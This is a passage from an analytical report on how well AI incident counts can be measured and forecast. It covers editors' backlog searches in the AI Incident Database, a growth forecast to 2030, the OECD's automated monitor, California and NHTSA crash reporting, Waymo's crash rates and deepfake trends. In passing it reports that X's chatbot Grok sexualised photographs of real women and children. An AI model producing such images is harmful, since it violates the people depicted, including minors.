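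Using the older figure is reasonable if both totals were counted soon after their years ended, because both are then missing a similar share of late entries. Comparing an early total with a revised one would be misleading. From February to July 2026, editors added 74 incidents from 2025. If Stanford HAI made its count at the start of February, when it took its figures from the OECD monitor, the 2025 total had reached about 436 by the end of July. Comparing 436 with 233 would give a growth rate of 87%, but much of that would be because editors had more months to find the 2025 incidents.

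The incident date can also be wrong or arbitrary. A catfishing campaign against a Welsh teenager lasted four years, but the database gives it a single date, 13 July 2026. Deepfakes that circulated during Ireland's 2024 election campaign are dated February 2025. An analyst who needs monthly counts has to accept many such dates.

### Clusters that come from editors' searches

Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, regularly publishes a list of new entries with their incident dates. Readers can use his three lists for November 2025 to July 2026 to separate new incidents from old ones that editors had only just found.

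| Entries created in | New entries | Incidents from those same months | Older or undated incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 62 | 46 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 45 | 64 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 56 | 92 |

New entries rose by 37% between the first period and the last. Incidents that occurred in the same three months they were added fell from 62 to 56, while older or undated ones doubled. An analyst who counted by entry date would see an acceleration that came entirely from work on the backlog.

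Some of that work focused on particular countries. Atherton (2026) explains in the *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April that he had been searching news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and southeastern Europe for incidents the database had missed. The roundup lists 12 incidents from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Most concern fake advertisements in which a well-known doctor or television host appears to endorse a cure. Seven of the 12 happened in 2024, out of ten incidents from that year in the whole roundup.

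The list for May to July has a larger cluster. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the election in Kosovo, looked more closely at the local press, and then searched for earlier incidents. This produced 15 entries for incidents between August 2025 and May 2026. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

The warning matters for trends in particular kinds of harm. Entries about political influence operations rose from 16 in the February–April list to 25 in the next one, an increase of 56%. But 14 of the 25 came from Kosovo, and three of the earlier 16 from Bulgaria. Without those entries, the number fell from 13 to 11.

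These searches make the database more complete and less biased towards English-language news, but they also change the recording probability. A fake political video in Kosovo had little chance of entering the database before the search and a much better chance during it. If the searches move to another country next year, the count will rise there instead.

A search affects the series differently depending on which date an analyst uses. By entry date, 15 related incidents fall within one three-month period, which increases the scatter. By incident date, the same search raises the counts of several months. Kosovo accounts for eight of the 28 incidents recorded for May 2026 and for six spread between August and December 2025. Neighbouring months then tend to have high counts together because one editor read the same newspapers for all of them.

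### How the forecast works

The forecasters counted incidents per year from the 1990s to 2025 and fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts that grow or shrink by a constant percentage. They also allowed the growth rate to change once, in 2021. In its simplest form, such a model is:

**log(expected count) = *a* + *b* × year + *c* × (years since 2021, or zero before then)**

The count grows by a factor of e^*b* each year until 2021 and by e^(*b* + *c*) afterwards. The forecast extends the second rate to 2030. The long record before 2021 therefore helps set the starting level but has little effect on the forecast growth rate, which depends on the totals for 2022 to 2025. The forecasters gave recent years extra weight so that the model would respond to acceleration, so even fewer years have much influence on the forecast.

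They placed the bend at 2021 because they saw recorded incidents start to rise faster around then. The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. The public and the editors could add incidents from earlier years only in retrospect, but they could add later ones as the news appeared. At least part of the bend may therefore come from a change in recording. Because the model has no bend after 2021, it also assumes that no similar change will happen before 2030.

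The total for 2025 was incomplete, so the forecasters scaled it up using the usual monthly pattern of reporting. For example, if 80% of a year's incidents are normally in the database by a certain date, a count of 280 becomes 350. This works only if the pattern is stable, and an unusually thorough search for old incidents would disrupt it.

The forecast's uncertainty range contains 90% of the results from many simulations run with slightly different assumptions. A separate logistic regression divided the total among seven kinds of risk and predicted the fastest growth in malicious use, misinformation and failures of AI system safety.

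The prediction for misinformation looks doubtful. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) used a language model to sort incidents in the same database by type, and found that reports of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. The two results may differ because of the classification or the weighting. The Kosovo search could also make reports of misinformation rise again in 2026 with no change in how often people make such videos.

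#### The test on past years

The forecasters tested their model on 2022, 2023 and 2024. They trained it on earlier years, predicted up to three years ahead, and compared its predictions with a simple baseline that extended the recent average. The model did much better than the baseline in 2024, when the count jumped, but did not beat it every year.

An average of earlier years is an easy baseline to beat when a count is rising. No earlier year had more than 149 incidents, so no such average could come close to the 233 recorded for 2024. A baseline that repeated the latest percentage growth would have been a fairer test, because the forecast for 2030 depends mainly on whether growth continues at that rate or slows.

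The bend causes a second problem, because a model trained only on years up to 2021 has no data from which to estimate growth after it. The forecasters knew about the bend because they had seen the later years. They also used the test errors to adjust their uncertainty settings, including how quickly the model allowed counts to grow. This is a sensible use of scarce data, but it leaves no unused years for checking whether a 90% interval contains the outcome 90% of the time. The 2030 forecast also reaches two years further ahead than any prediction in the test.

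### The growth rate does most of the work

Much of the forecast can be reproduced without the statistical model. If the count keeps growing by 55% a year, it will be 1.55⁵, or 8.9, times as high in 2030 as in 2025, which is close to the middle of the predicted range. A sixfold rise needs growth of 43% a year and an elevenfold rise needs 62%, so the whole range spans only 19 percentage points of annual growth.

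Counting error alone accounts for an interval about that wide. If the totals for 2023 and 2025 are Poisson counts and growth is constant, a 90% interval for the annual growth rate runs from 44% to 69%, which compounds to a 6- to 14-fold rise over five years. But the Poisson model assumes that incidents are independent, and editors' searches produce related entries in groups. If the variance is 12 times the mean, similar to the overdispersion Abraham and colleagues found in monthly counts by report date, the same calculation gives a rise of about 2- to 37-fold.

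The largest uncertainty is whether growth will stay constant at all. Several curves fit the three published totals about equally well.

| Assumption after 2025 | Incidents in 2030 | Compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 55% every year | 3,240 | 8.9 times |
| Growth as a power of time, with 2020 as year 1 | 1,360 | 3.8 times |
| Growth of 45% in 2026, falling by 10 points each year | 1,070 | 3.0 times |
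| 129 more incidents every year, as from 2024 to 2025 | 1,010 | 2.8 times |

The power curve passes through 149 incidents in 2023 and 362 in 2025. It gives 243 for 2024, 10 more than the actual total of 233, and that difference is smaller than the Poisson standard deviation of 15. The data therefore do not rule out the curve, which predicts less than half as many incidents in 2030 as constant growth does.

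The forecasters acknowledge that their model lets incidents increase indefinitely, and that growth would probably level off once most people had adopted AI. They also leave out future policies, and say they are forecasting recorded incidents, not all harm. These limits are hard to reconcile with their recommendation that policymakers concentrate on the three kinds of risk with the fastest predicted growth, since a forecast of recorded incidents is better suited to planning how many editors the database will need.

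A sixfold rise from 362 would give those editors about 180 incidents a month to record in 2030, and an elevenfold rise about 330. They created about 49 entries a month from May to July 2026, the busiest of the three periods. Without more staff or automation, they could not record the forecast number of incidents even if that many occurred.

### What 2026 looks like so far

Atherton's lists add up to 166 incidents for January to July 2026, of which Atherton listed the first 13 at the end of January. The monthly figures seem to show a steep decline.

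| Month of incident | In the database by end of January | Added February–April | Added May–July | Total by end of July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 13 | 17 | 7 | 37 |
| February | | 24 | 5 | 29 |
| March | | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| April | | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| May | | | 28 | 28 |
| June | | | 13 | 13 |
| July | | | 15 | 15 |

Reporting lag accounts for most of the decline. At the end of January, the database held only 13 of the 37 January incidents it would hold six months later. The figures for June and July are probably just as incomplete.

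The earlier lists allow a rough correction for this. The count of incidents from November 2025 to January 2026 was 62 at the end of January, 90 three months later and 107 after six months. If later incidents are added at the same pace, the count for May to July will rise from 56 to about 97 by the end of January 2027, and the count for February to April will rise from 73 to about 87. The total for 2026 would then be about 350 if August to October turns out like May to July, and if November and December match the 49 incidents recorded for those months of 2025 by the end of January 2026.

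That is slightly below the 362 that Stanford HAI reported for 2025, which was probably counted at a similar point in the following year. If growth is steady, the forecast implies about 520 to 585 incidents in 2026. To reach even the sixfold figure, the count would have to grow from 350 by 58% a year for the next four years.

The estimate of 350 is uncertain. Late entries arrived faster for February to April than for the months before, and using that pace raises the total to about 370. Atherton mentions several notable late-July incidents involving AI agents that he had not yet listed, and AI-assisted cyberattacks in the autumn could raise the count further. A new search in another country could add dozens of entries. But reaching 520 would require roughly twice as many incidents from August to December as estimated.

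The number of harmful events could rise while the count of new incidents stays flat, if the editors' time is the main limit on that count. The editors created more entries than before and spent more of their effort on old incidents. Atherton listed 101 new entries for August to October 2025, so the quarterly intake changed little until it jumped in May to July 2026, as one would expect if a few people do most of the work.

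### What the three effects would do to the forecast

Regime drift is the most important of the three, and the only one for which there is direct evidence. The editors report that their searches change from one period to the next, and Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media attention. Neither source gives the share of the 55% growth that comes from changes in recording, so a forecaster cannot subtract it. Official reports can help where they exist, such as those on self-driving car collisions in California, but most kinds of incident in the database have no such check.

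Drift could make the forecast too high or too low. Journalists may tire of deepfake scams and report fewer of them, or the database may start using software to find stories and so record more incidents. Either change could happen within a year, and a model with constant growth after 2021 does not account for it.

Long memory (the Joseph effect) would widen the forecast's range, because the recent fast growth could be part of a long high spell. The four annual totals from 2022 to 2025 are too few to show whether it is. With so few points, the usual rule for the local Whittle method allows only two frequencies. The memory parameter *d* then has a standard error of 0.35, which is large because stationary long memory only spans values of *d* from 0 to 0.5.

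Monthly counts are somewhat more useful, because the 55 months from January 2022 to July 2026 allow 13 waves and a standard error of 0.14. But the analyst would first have to remove the growth, using a curve whose shape is unknown, and correct the latest months for late entries. Even a clear sign of correlation would be ambiguous, because a search like the one in Kosovo can make monthly counts correlated when the events may have been independent. Splitting the incidents by company to compare many shorter histories would not help much either, because more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer, according to Booth.

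Heavy tails (the Noah effect) hardly affect a forecast of the number of entries, because each incident counts once, however severe it is. In late December 2025, X's chatbot Grok began sexualising photographs of real women and children, and Booth reports one estimate that it produced 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The database has one main entry for this, one for a Swedish investment scam with 5,000 victims, and one for a couple in Florida who lost $45,000.

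The forecasters suggest using the number of news reports per incident as a sign of its severity. That number also depends on how newsworthy the incident is and how many of the reports people submit to the database, so an incident with one famous victim could rank as more severe than one with thousands of unknown victims.

### The OECD's automated count

The OECD monitor does not depend on editors' time, so it offers a useful comparison. Its process is described in OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Event Registry, a company that tracks the news, groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events. The monitor then takes the events related to AI and processes them in four steps:

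1. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm.
2. The same models classify each article separately. If most of the articles disagree with the label of the event, their label replaces it.
3. Another model writes a summary and adds details such as the country and the type of harm.
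4. The software finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

The OECD introduced this method in November 2024 and is now reclassifying earlier entries, which it had classified with older machine-learning techniques. Until it finishes, the series may contain a level shift unrelated to harm. Reclassification should reduce that problem, but data downloaded on different dates can show different counts for the same period. Replacing one of the language models could cause another shift.

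The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 19,565 by 3 December, an increase of about 32 a day. That is about 20 times the rate at which editors added entries to the AI Incident Database from May to July. The monitor's totals do not separate new events from reclassified ones, so some of the increase may be older events.

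The total also includes many public statements about the risks of AI. Of the 17 most recent entries on 3 December with a visible classification, nine were hazards. They included Elon Musk warning of human extinction, the Greek prime minister telling students about deepfakes, and Denmark's central bank describing risks to financial stability. If public figures discuss the dangers of AI more often, this part of the count rises even if nothing else changes.

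Counting only incidents excludes warnings but still includes repeats. For example, one incident from 2 December was Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books, which the company had agreed to in 2025. The settlement returned to the news because the books included a Croatian novelist's work. Stanford HAI reports that incidents alone peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. It also notes that both databases show a sharp increase. Since both depend on the news, their agreement is only weak evidence that harm grew at the same rate.

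#### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD also measures incidents as a share of all AI-related events in the news. At a conference in January 2026, it reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their share "remains stable" (OECD, 2026). According to the monitor's front page, incidents have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". The two statements may cover different periods, but the front page gives no dates.

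Incident stories can rise in number while falling as a share of all AI news. If they increase by 80% while all AI news doubles, their share falls by 10%. A forecaster who extended the count would predict a steep rise, while one who extended the share would predict a slow decline.

Dividing by AI news corrects for one source of drift, growing media attention to AI, but it does not produce a harm rate, because AI news is a poor measure of use. A stock-market boom or a wave of product launches adds to the denominator even if nobody uses AI more, and people may use chatbots far more while journalists lose interest. The share can also hide opposite movements in different kinds of harm. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share, some a shrinking one, and others come and go.

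## Self-driving cars in California, where news counts can be checked against required reports

California offers a rare independent check on news-based totals, which cannot show how much of a rise comes from closer press attention. Companies that test self-driving cars there must tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) about every collision that causes damage or injury, and report each year how many miles the cars drove. Abraham and colleagues used these records to find out how much a news-based incident count reveals about crashes.

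### Two records that barely agree

The news-based series contains the 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from July 2014 to February 2025. No month has more than four, and 57% of months have none. The DMV series has up to 22 collisions a month, and its 793 reports average about ten a month if they all date from 2019 or later. News incidents averaged 0.8 a month between December 2020 and November 2024. Even if every news incident were a California collision, fewer than one collision in ten would have entered the database.

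The correlation between the two monthly series is 0.123, where 1 would mean they rise and fall in step. Because journalists may report crashes late, the team also shifted the news series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the news two months behind. Unrelated series of this length often produce correlations up to about 0.2 by chance, so neither figure differs significantly from zero.

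With so few incidents, the correlation was unlikely to be high. Suppose collisions average ten a month with a standard deviation of 5, and each has an independent 8% chance of reaching the database. Incidents would then depend only on collisions and chance, but the correlation would still be only about 0.42. The actual correlation is well below that, so the small number of incidents only partly explains why it is low.

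The two series also cover different events. The 75 incidents include Tesla cars with a human supervising, crashes in other states, and a case in which the navigation app Waze directed drivers during a wildfire. The DMV could not have recorded most of these. Excluding them before calculating the correlation would have made the test fairer.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months of each series into six phases borrowed from epidemiology, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". The rules use the level of the count and its slope over three months. The two series received the same phase in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa expresses this gap as a share of the largest possible improvement on chance:

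**κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. High agreement was impossible here because the news series had no incidents in 54% of months, and the rules put those months in a phase that no DMV month received. In the other 39 months the two series agreed 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance, which is still weak agreement but better than κ suggests.

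The phases also depend on small differences in the cut-off for high risk. A month with one incident is 0.44 standard deviations above the average. The paper gives a cut-off of 0.3, which would put 30% of months in the "endemic unmitigated" phase, but its table has only 10% there, which matches a cut-off of 0.5.

The length of the comparison is uncertain. The paper gives 85 months for January 2019 to February 2025, and its percentages are consistent with 85, though that period is only 74 months long. The DMV data may run to January 2026, 11 months after the incident data end. If the paper counted those extra months as zeros in the news series, they distorted both the correlation and the agreement. The figures are reliable enough to call the relationship "weak", but not to report to three decimal places.

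### The Cruise suspension and other breaks

In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise suspended operations that month. The collisions it reported to the DMV fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, and a search for level shifts found a break within three months of the suspension.

The news-based series rose instead, averaging 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, or about two extra incidents in half a year. That increase is well within chance variation, but the series showed no sign of the fall. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase to a surge in press coverage. A forecaster using only the news count would have missed that a major operator had taken its cars off the road.

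The team also searched for breaks in the combined DMV reports of all companies and in the news series. They used a method called PELT, which divides a series into segments with constant averages by minimising the sum of squared deviations from those averages plus a fixed penalty for each break.

| Series | Breaks found |
|---|---|
| News incidents | February 2021, October 2022, November 2024 |
| DMV collisions | April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023, November 2024 |

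Abraham and colleagues link the DMV breaks to changes in testing during the pandemic and to the Cruise suspension, although the break nearest the suspension comes two months before it. The software may have considered only every fifth month, which could explain the gap, since every break in both series falls a multiple of five months after January 2019. If so, there were only about 14 possible dates, and three breaks in one series and five in the other would coincide about once by chance. The two coincidences observed are therefore weak evidence that the series share any breaks.

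The breaks in the news series may not be real. The team chose a low penalty (2.43), partly because the resulting breaks lined up with known events. By a rough calculation, that penalty would produce at least one false break more than half the time in independent counts with a constant average and the same variance as the news series.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts, rather than a statistical model, should interpret the incidents. From the incident reports they identified Waymo's first California incident in February 2016, the arrival of Cruise by June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. Their approach finds changes in exposure that are not visible in the monthly count, but the team already knew the history, so this was not a blind test. Their reasoning also assumes that companies rarely let their cars become more dangerous, so an analyst who adopts it cannot use the incidents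 to check whether the cars are getting safer.

### Correcting for miles driven

Companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California from December 2020 to November 2024, with a monthly peak of 1.05 million in August 2023. The database has 39 incidents for the same period, or 1.67 per million miles.

A straight line fitted to the monthly counts falls by 0.007 incidents a month, which is indistinguishable from flat given the scatter. A line fitted to the monthly rates falls by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, which would halve the rate over four years, from about 2.2 to 1.1. But the p-value is 0.274, and the 95% interval for the slope runs from about −0.065 to +0.019. The upper end would mean a rise of about 70% over the same period. Abraham and colleagues infer that the count is driven by growing deployment rather than growing danger. That is plausible, but 39 incidents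 are too few to establish it.

The numerator and denominator also do not match, because the incidents come from several states and the miles only from California. The miles also leave out some driving within California. CollisionWeek describes the annual reports as a record of testing, not meant for comparing companies. *Reporting Collisions*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, likewise applies to cars operating under a testing permit, and the California DMV issues a separate permit for deployment. When a company moves from testing to a commercial service, it may have to report less even as its cars drive more. The DMV record therefore has regime drift of its own, although it is much less sensitive to the news than the AI Incident Database.

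DMV collisions per mile would be a more useful rate than news incidents per mile, because the collision and mileage figures would come from the same companies in the same state, and press attention would affect neither. Abraham and colleagues divided only the news incidents by miles.

### How the choice of data and model changes the trend

The paper contains at least five different trends for self-driving incidents.

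| What the analysts counted | Period | Trend | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents by date of occurrence, negative binomial model | 2014–2025 | Up 44% every 37 months | 0.007 |
| Incidents by date of occurrence, straight line | 2014–2025 | Up 0.006 a month | 0.775 |
| Incidents, straight line | Dec 2020–Nov 2024 | Down 0.007 a month | None given |
| Incidents per million miles, straight line | Dec 2020–Nov 2024 | Down 0.023 a month | 0.274 |
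| News reports by date of publication | 2014–2025 | Down (rate ratio 0.357) | Below 0.001 |

The model in the first row assumes growth by a constant percentage, estimated at 12% a year. This raises the expected count from about 0.31 incidents a month in 2014 to 1.08 in 2025. The second row seems to show no significant trend when a straight line is fitted to the same data. Abraham and colleagues explain that the two models measure time in different units, but changing the units cannot change a p-value.

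The published p-value for the straight line is probably a mistake. A rise from 0.31 to 1.08 over 127 months is 0.006 a month, so the trend is nearly the same in both models. With a variance of 0.75 and 128 months, the standard error of a straight-line slope is about 0.002. The slope is nearly three times that, which gives a p-value of about 0.004, so the rise is significant in both models.

The choice of period and what to count matters more. From the end of 2020 the count is flat or slightly falling, so most of the rise came earlier. Counting news reports by publication date reverses the trend, probably because the early fatal crashes involving Tesla and Uber drew far more articles than later incidents. A forecaster could predict growth, stability or steep decline depending on which series they extended.

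The long-run rise in the news count is small compared with the growth in exposure. Abraham and colleagues estimate that deployment grew roughly a hundredfold over the decade, while the fitted count grew 3.5-fold. The count per mile would then have fallen by a factor of about 30. Safer cars could explain this, but so could journalists losing interest in minor crashes, and we can't separate the two using the news count.

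### Overdispersion that comes from counting reports

The same difference between incidents and reports explains why the paper gives a variance of 1.2 times the mean for incidents but 12 to 14 times the mean in its general discussion of methods. The higher figure fits a count of news reports. The 75 incidents have 565 reports between them, an average of 4.4 a month, and the paper gives a variance of 64.85 for what its forecasting model leaves unexplained. That variance is about 15 times the average number of reports, and it could not describe monthly incident counts, which never exceed four.

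Suppose incidents follow a Poisson distribution and each one produces *R* news reports in the same month. Then, for the monthly number of reports:

**variance / mean = average of *R* + (variance of *R* / average of *R*)**

The average incident has 7.5 reports. If the standard deviation of *R*, the number of reports per incident, is 6.4, then independent incidents at a constant rate are enough to give report counts a variance-to-mean ratio of 7.5 + 41/7.5, or about 13. The reports on one incident may be spread over many months, since they appear an average of 170 days after the event. This lowers the peaks but makes counts in neighbouring months more alike, which can look like memory.

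The incidents themselves are close to Poisson. Under a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.62 incidents a month, 54% of months would have no incidents, and 57% did. The variance exceeds the mean by 0.13, and the gradual rise in the average accounts for about 0.05 of that. A Poisson process with the same gradual rise has about an even chance of producing a month with four incidents over 128 months, although one clustering method labelled the only such month an "extreme spike".

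### What the data show about long memory and heavy tails

Abraham and colleagues also fitted a standard forecasting model, ARIMA(0,1,1), which describes how the count changes from one month to the next:

**this month's count − last month's count = new shock − 0.954 × last month's shock**

If the coefficient were 1, the terms would cancel, leaving independent shocks around a fixed average. At 0.954, the next forecast moves by only 4.6% of the last forecast's error. If the forecast is 0.8 incidents and four occur, the next forecast rises by 0.15. The small part that persists may just reflect the long-run rise.

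This result shows little sign of long memory (the Joseph effect), but Poisson scatter could easily hide it in counts this small. The local Whittle method would not help much, because it would use 23 waves and so give *d* a standard error of 0.10 even before allowing for that scatter.

The model forecasts 0.8 incidents for every month in the year from March 2025, with a 95% range from −0.9 to 2.5. A count cannot be negative, and a Poisson model with the same average gives a range of zero to three. The flat forecast is a bigger problem because, if exposure keeps growing, incidents can stay at 0.8 a month only if the harm rate or the recording probability falls just as fast.

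The severity scores cannot show whether there are heavy tails (the Noah effect), because they leave known deaths out of the top class. They come from a field about national-security impact, and 72 of the 75 incidents fall in the lowest two classes. Of the three in the next class up, one is the Waze wildfire case, another concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software, and the third is the Cruise dragging, which the severity list dates to January 2023, nine months too early. The scores are also too crude to support Abraham and colleagues' reading of the slight upward trend in the severity-weighted series (p = 0.078) as a possible shift towards more serious incidents.

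Federal crash reports are better on severity, but they give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt, as Waymo notes in explaining its safety statistics methods. To estimate a tail exponent for casualties, an analyst would have to add those numbers from police or medical records.

### Changes to the federal reporting order

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies across the United States to report crashes involving automated driving. Its Standing General Order covers commercial robotaxis as well as test cars, which avoids one of the gaps in California's rules. But NHTSA has changed the order several times. An amendment in April 2023 introduced a five-day reporting deadline, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). This mainly affects reporting lag, but the next amendment changed which crashes companies must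 report.

Before that change, companies had to report even trivial damage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the example of a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, sets a damage threshold of $1,000 for crashes without serious consequences. Below that amount, a company must still report a crash if its self-driving car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. For example, a company no longer has to report a crash in which another driver bumps its stationary robotaxi and does $600 of damage, but it must still report one in which its robotaxi bumps another car and does the same damage.

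Companies must still report any crash, whatever the damage, in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, or a vehicle needs a tow truck. The amendment also ended most duplicate reports. When several companies are responsible for one vehicle, only one now has to report a crash unless another has materially different information. The IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records from the older data.

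Both changes lower the number of reports without making anyone safer. In a hypothetical month with 100 crashes, duplicates used to bring the number of reports to 130. If 15 of those crashes now fall below the threshold and each of the rest produces one report, the count drops 35%, to 85. Minor crashes make up a large part of the real data. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour.

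A forecaster who fits one trend line to data from before and after June 2025 will therefore underestimate growth. NHTSA publishes the data from before and after the amendment in separate files, so the break is at least visible. The agency also warns that totals in some of its charts can exceed the number of crashes. Crashes in which an airbag deployed make a more consistent series, because companies had to report them both before and after the amendment.

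In May 2026, NHTSA sought approval to collect data for three more years under the 2025 rules. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that reports of minor "fender benders" seldom help investigators, and that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. For the same reason, the agency declined to collect total mileage. It can ask a company for mileage during an investigation, but the public record still lacks the mileage figures needed to calculate a harm rate.

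NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes of self-driving vehicles a year. The IIHS researchers found 736 on public roads from 2021 to 2024, after removing duplicates and irrelevant records. Even allowing for the different methods, the yearly count would be more than 20 times as high, although the reporting rules are narrower. NHTSA also plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which could change the definition of a reportable crash again.

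### Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so its crash rate is the best available example of a harm rate for an AI system. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its federal crash reports with police crash records for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
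|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo excludes freeways from the human-driver figures and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this increase, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

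The figure for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, against 58 expected from human drivers. Accounting only for chance variation in the Waymo count gives a range of roughly 85% to 99% fewer serious-injury crashes. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically reliable result. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because catastrophic crashes are rare and the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

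In the independent IIHS study, researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the 736 crashes to the police, and kept only the 22% that met this test. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis.

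The result depends heavily on which crashes are compared. If the 22% share also holds for Waymo's driverless cars, the 64 crashes came from a total of about 290. Comparing all 290 with police-reported human crashes would have made Waymo's rate look about 45% higher than the human rate, whereas the like-for-like comparison puts it 68% lower. The judgement about what people would report is therefore a weak point, though it may make Waymo look worse than it should, because people fail to report about half of all crashes, including many that the law requires them to report.

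The results also differ by city. Police-reportable crashes were 76% less frequent in Phoenix, 71% less frequent in Los Angeles and 35% less frequent in San Francisco, but 4% more frequent in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. It also argues that human drivers are too low a standard. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That average is the right comparison for estimating how many crashes the cars prevent now, but it does not show how the cars compare with a careful, sober driver.

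The 2025 amendment also creates a small gap in Waymo's injury figures. Waymo describes every crash with an alleged injury as reportable, but the order exempts crashes in which another vehicle hit the company's car, the damage was less than $1,000 and the injury did not require a trip to hospital. Few crashes probably qualify, since a robotaxi's sensors are expensive to repair. The equal reduction in airbag crashes, which the gap doesn't affect, also suggests it makes little difference.

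Waymo's count of injury crashes can rise sharply even if its harm rate stays constant. Its driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in the four years of the IIHS study. They covered about the same distance in three months of 2026, as the total reported by Waymo (2026) rose from just over 220 million miles at the end of March to 271.3 million at the end of June. At a constant rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, each period would produce about 34 injury crashes, so they would occur about 16 times as often in those three months as during the study.

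The harm rate appears steady, but a change would be slow to show in the published figures. Waymo reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes at both 170 million and 220 million miles. Each figure covers all the miles driven so far, so years of older data dilute any recent change. If the injury-crash rate had doubled between April and June 2026, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. To detect such a change promptly, an analyst would have to subtract the earlier totals and calculate a separate rate for each quarter.

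## Deepfake incidents and the search for a break in the series

No authority collects reports of deepfakes (fake images, videos or recordings that imitate real people), so deepfake incidents have no equivalent of California's collision and mileage records. Abraham and colleagues used 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated March 2017 to September 2025, to look for changes in the underlying risk. After adjusting the counts for the availability of tools and for public attention, they concluded that risk rose to a lasting higher level in March 2022, almost a year before the recorded count surged.

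| Period | Months | Incidents per month |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017–June 2020 | 40 | 0.2 |
| July 2020–September 2021 | 15 | 0.3 |
| October 2021–December 2022 | 15 | 0.7 |
| January 2023–January 2025 | 25 | 6.7 |
| February–September 2025 | 8 | 13.2 |

The increase in recorded deepfake incidents is large enough to see without a statistical test. It is harder to tell whether the change was abrupt, when it began, and how much of it came from wider use of deepfakes or closer attention to them.

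### Correcting recent months for reporting lag

The usual correction for reporting lag, called nowcasting, is:

**corrected count = recorded count ÷ share of incidents normally recorded by that age**

If 40% of a month's incidents are normally recorded by the end of that month, the correction raises a count of 6 to 15. It also magnifies random variation, because each extra recorded incident adds 2.5 to the estimate. Abraham and colleagues corrected only the last four months and never multiplied a count by more than five. They chose that period because 97.7% of deepfake incidents since 2021 had appeared in the news within four months, half of them within a day.

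But editors may not create an entry until long after the first news report. In Atherton's lists, which cover all kinds of incident, the count for January 2026 nearly tripled over the next six months, with about a fifth of the incidents added in the last three. Lag estimates also tend to be too short because they come only from incidents already recorded. An event from mid-2025 that takes a year to surface could not appear in data collected in October 2025.

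This correction hardly affects the March 2022 result, because the last four months make up less than a tenth of the 43 months after the break. It has a much larger effect on a forecast that starts from the latest counts.

### Turning counts into a risk signal

Abraham and colleagues next fitted a negative binomial regression to predict each month's count:

**log(expected count) = log(tool index) + *a* + *b* × time + *c* × time² + *d* × search interest**

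The tool index stands in for exposure. It counts the stars, or bookmarks, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub gave to eight popular open-source projects for swapping faces or cloning voices. Each star loses half its weight every 24 months. Stars measure interest in a tool rather than use, and the index leaves out commercial services. The index runs from 10 to 100, so measured exposure can grow at most tenfold. The monthly count grew more than fiftyfold, and the other terms have to account for the rest of that growth.

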